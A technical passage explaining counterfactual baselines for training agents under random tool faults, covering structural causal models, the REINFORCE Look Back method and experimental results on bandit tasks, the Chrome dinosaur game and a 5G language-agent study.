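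Training with artificial faults would be a natural place to start using these baselines, since the trainer knows which faults it added. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) combines clean runs with runs that have unclear instructions or tool faults, and raises the difficulty as the agent improves. If a group contains both kinds of run, using a single average as the baseline will tend to penalise the actions in the harder runs. A separate baseline for each condition would remove that penalty.

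The experiments that support conditioned baselines used simulated queues, video streams, robots and small games. Nobody appears to have published a test on language-model agents with tool faults. Sakib registered a comparison with "blocking baselines" for a later stage of his study but did not run it. It would probably have been such a test, since blocking in statistics means comparing cases that share a condition. As a first step that requires no training, developers could freeze a model, generate runs under separate schedules, and calculate the variance of the update with and without the logged faults in the baseline.

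## Estimating what would have happened under the same luck

A baseline that uses logged faults requires an average reward for each condition, which is hard to estimate when the condition is rare. Developers can instead take a single run and estimate its counterfactual outcome, which is the reward a different action would have earned with the same random events. In a simulator with event keys, they can find this by running the alternative under the same schedule. On a live service they can't repeat the schedule, so they need a model of how the service would have responded.

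### A run as fixed functions and random draws

A structural causal model describes a run with fixed functions that take random inputs:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the state of the environment, aᵢ is the agent's action, and uᵢ is a random draw the agent does not influence, such as whether the tool is working. Together they fully determine the next state. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows how to write any decision process used in reinforcement learning this way.

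Finding a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the random draw from what happened in the run.
2. Replace the agent's action with the alternative.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred draw.

In the booking example, the draw is the tool's state. A hasty run reveals that state through the reward, and a careful run reveals it when the agent checks the booking.

| Observed run | Inferred tool state | Reward with the other method | Gain from being careful |
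|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, failed | Faulty | 1 | +1 |
| Hasty, succeeded | Healthy | 1 | 0 |
| Careful, first request failed | Faulty | 0 | +1 |
| Careful, first request worked | Healthy | 1 | 0 |

Being careful would have turned the hasty run's 0 into a 1 when the tool was faulty, and would have changed nothing when the tool was healthy. The average gain over all hasty runs is 0.5, which is the true difference in expected reward between the methods.

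Developers who infer the draw from real runs also don't need to know how often faults occur. Suppose the tool works 80 per cent of the time in a developer's model but only half the time in reality. Hasty runs simulated from scratch would earn 0.8 on average. If the developer instead reads the tool's state from each recorded careful run and works out what the hasty method would have earned, the average is the correct 0.5.

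Buesing and colleagues expect this approach to do better than fresh simulation when the functions are accurate but the distribution of the random draws is hard to model. They tested it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and hid most of the grid from the agent at each step. Inferring the layout from recorded play gave better results than simulating new puzzles. However, the estimates are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the model matches the real environment.

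### Why data cannot settle the answer

In the booking example, f is known, but usually it isn't, and even unlimited data may not determine it. Suppose an agent picks one of two booking sites, and each site succeeds half the time. At least three causal models fit these facts.

| Model | If site A failed, would site B have worked? |
|---|---|
| Both sites use one service, so they work or fail together | No |
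| Exactly one site works at any time | Yes |
| The sites fail independently | Half the time |

If each run tries only one site, no number of runs can show which model is right.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes whose probabilities depend on the action.

| Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
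|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to generate an outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, draw a random number and see which segment it lands in. Suppose the original action led to outcome 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number gives outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities in the table, so we cannot infer the order from data.

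An extra assumption can single out one answer. When there are two actions and the result is success or failure, a common assumption is monotonicity, which means that the action with the higher success rate never fails where the other would have succeeded. Monotonicity holds for the careful method, but the two booking sites have equal success rates, so it would imply that they always work or fail together. If only one site works at a time, that implication is false, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

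For more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag propose a similar rule. The outcome can switch from 2 to 3 only if the alternative action makes 3 more likely relative to 2. In their example, the alternative action makes 3 less likely and leaves 2 unchanged, so the rule excludes the first ordering. This rule is also an untestable assumption. Oberst and Sontag want to flag individual medical cases for experts to review, so a wrong counterfactual could mislead someone. Training an agent is less demanding, because only the average update has to be right.

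### Editing a real run

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use counterfactuals as baselines. Their method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), has three steps.

1. The agent completes one real run.
2. From a state in that run, a model predicts G − 1 alternative continuations. The policy samples new actions for each, but the random draws stay the same as in the real run.
3. Each of the G runs gets the average reward of the others as its baseline, as in the leave-one-out method.

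The model in step 2 is a counterfactual world model. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it has to generate every detail that depends on chance. A counterfactual world model also receives the actual outcome and edits it. For a hotel website, an ordinary model would have to generate the rooms and prices, while a counterfactual model could copy them from the page the agent saw and change only what the new action affects.

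Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the counterfactual model's error that doesn't depend on how complicated the random draws are. An ordinary model has no such guarantee, because it must learn the distribution of those draws.

RLB's average update is exactly right if the random draws are independent of one another and of the policy's parameters, the predictions follow a causal model exactly, and each predicted run samples its actions afresh.

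The causal model must give the right probabilities for every state and action, but it doesn't have to be the true model. Each predicted run, taken by itself, then has the same distribution as a real run. The choice of model changes only how the runs in a group vary together, which affects the variance of the update but not its average. The results below show this for the two booking sites, with groups of two runs and an agent equally likely to pick either site.

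| Assumption about the sites | Average update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| They work or fail together | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one works | 0 | 0.125 |
| They fail independently | 0 | 0.0625 |

The correct average is 0 because the sites are equally good. The first assumption gives the least noisy update even if only one site works at a time, so a false answer about an individual run can be useful in training.

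### When luck outweighs interaction

RLB does not always reduce noise. Kim and colleagues prove that its update is no noisier than that of independent runs if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(G + 4)) · σ_inter

Here σ_luck is the standard deviation of the policy's average reward across the random draws. Its square is the variance between schedules used in the luck share. For each course of action, the gap between its reward and that average also has a standard deviation, and the interaction, σ_inter, is the largest of these. Luck must exceed interaction by a factor of 3.8 in groups of four and 4.5 in groups of eight.

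The booking example falls far short of the condition. The policy's average reward is 1 with a healthy tool and 0.5 with a faulty one, so σ_luck is 0.25. The careful method beats that average by 0 with a healthy tool and by 0.5 with a faulty one, and the hasty method falls below it by the same amounts, so σ_inter is also 0.25. Missing the condition does not by itself mean that RLB is noisier than independent runs. However, the paper's exact variance formula gives the same variances for this example as shared seeds did, so RLB is noisier than independent runs in groups of eight.

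The condition also fails on any task where the policy has some chance of acting in a way that succeeds under every draw. The reward for acting that way is always 1, so the gap between that reward and the policy's average varies exactly as much as the average does. This makes σ_inter at least as large as σ_luck. Tasks used to train an agent to cope with faults are often like this. RLB may still reduce noise on them, as shared seeds did for Sakib's agent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

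Adding more predicted runs reduces the variance of a group's update only up to a point, because they all share the luck of one real run. In the booking example, the variance stays above 0.0156 however large the group is. Only more real runs can reduce it below that.

Errors in the world model are a more serious problem because they bias the update. If the model wrongly predicts that a careful booking would have failed whenever a hasty one did, the average update in groups of two falls from 0.125 to 0.0625.

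### Tests on simple tasks and a game

Kim and colleagues first adapted the number-matching bandit task that Mesnard and colleagues had used to test Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA). The numbers run from −10 to 10, and random noise shifts the agent's choice. The table compares the updates at two noise levels, with RLB and independent runs each using groups of four. Relative bias is the error in the average update divided by the size of the correct update.

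| Method | Variance, noise 30 | Variance, noise 60 | Relative bias, noise 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, real simulator | 18,794 | 268,276 | None |
| Independent runs, learned world model | 18,539 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| CCA | 8,465 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 1,551 | 5,989 | None |
| RLB, learned counterfactual model | 1,551 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

At the higher noise level, RLB's variance was about 45 times lower than that of independent runs. The learned model did well because the counterfactual is easy to calculate in this task. Subtracting the agent's choice from the observed result gives the noise, and adding that noise to another choice gives the counterfactual result. The reward also has no lower limit, so luck can change it far more than it could change a reward of 0 or 1.

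Training the model fully was important. At noise level 30, the relative bias was 1.43 with a partly trained model and 0.0025 with a fully trained one.

The second task linked several copies of the bandit by giving every agent the same reward, based on all the agents' errors, so the other agents' choices are noise for any one agent. Finding true counterfactuals for ten agents in groups of four takes 31 interactions with the environment per update, while using a learned model takes only one. For the same number of interactions, RLB with true counterfactuals therefore did worse than CCA, while RLB with learned models did better.

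The third test used the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, in which a running dinosaur must avoid cacti and birds. Jumping nearly always works in the original, so Kim and colleagues made some obstacles require ducking or standing still. Because they had no paired runs from which to learn counterfactuals, they trained an image generator on 150,000 recorded decisions to predict the next frame. Running the generator backwards from a real frame recovers the noise that would have produced it, and running it forwards from that noise with a different action gives the counterfactual frame.

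They trained each method fifteen times. The table shows means and standard deviations across those training runs.

| Method | Collisions per obstacle | Decisions before first collision |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7.57% ± 3.47 | 72.4 ± 18.6 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 9.53% ± 14.65 | 89.7 ± 31.7 |
| Independent runs, real game | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Independent runs, learned world model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
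| RLB, true counterfactuals | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLB, learned counterfactual model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

RLB had the lowest collision rates, but the averages overstate its lead. The 4-point gap between true counterfactuals and independent runs in the real game has a standard error of about 3.7 points. A spread of 14 points around a mean of 7 suggests that a few training runs went very badly. One run with a 59 per cent collision rate and fourteen at 3.6 per cent would give almost the same mean and spread. The results are therefore better evidence that RLB trains reliably than that it typically produces a better agent.

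In measurements at three points in training, the variance of the update was 27 to 60 per cent lower with true counterfactuals than with independent runs in the real game. With the learned model, the variance ranged from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher than with independent runs. The learned model also added a measurable bias at the earliest point.

### The gap to language agents

These environments are much simpler than the ones language agents work in. In the dinosaur game, the next obstacle is the same whatever the agent does, so the model can copy it. But when an agent searches for hotels in Paris, the results are little help in predicting what a search for Lyon would have returned. The model would have to generate that page from scratch, much as an ordinary world model does.

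Long outages break one of the conditions for an unbiased update. RLB treats the random draws at different steps as independent, but an outage that the agent can't see may affect many calls in a row. Kim and colleagues leave such hidden, lasting causes to future work. Longer runs are also a difficulty because their upper limit on the bias grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. All else being equal, that limit is about six times as high for a 50-step run as for the 20-step runs in the game.

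*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents a counterfactual model for a language-model agent, but doesn't use it to train the agent. The agent, which uses Llama 3 8B, turns an operator's request into settings for a 5G base station and then reports how the network performed. The counterfactual model estimates what the report would have been if the operator had asked for something else, such as more users.

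The software can record the random numbers that chose each token, so the agent's randomness is easy to reuse, but the network's randomness has to be inferred. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer it, using examples from a simplified simulator. The "real" network in their tests was a more detailed simulator, so they could find the true counterfactual by rerunning it with the same seed. The average errors on 100 test cases are below.

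| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual model | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| New run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual model was more accurate than trying the new request on the "real" network, because the luck changes with each run. GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose the counterfactual model's report as the closest match to the true one in 92 of the 100 cases. The method can also generate several candidate reports, with a statistical guarantee on how often at least one of them is acceptable.

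The errors shrank as Farzaneh and colleagues made the simulator's radio model more realistic. Some error remained even when that model matched the "real" network's, because the method still had to infer the random draws. They tested only one request and one set of actions at a time, and leave longer interactions to future work.

Developers with a seeded simulator of an agent's tools could run the same kind of check before using a counterfactual model in training. They would compare the model's predictions with true counterfactuals, especially after the agent's actions diverge from the recorded run.
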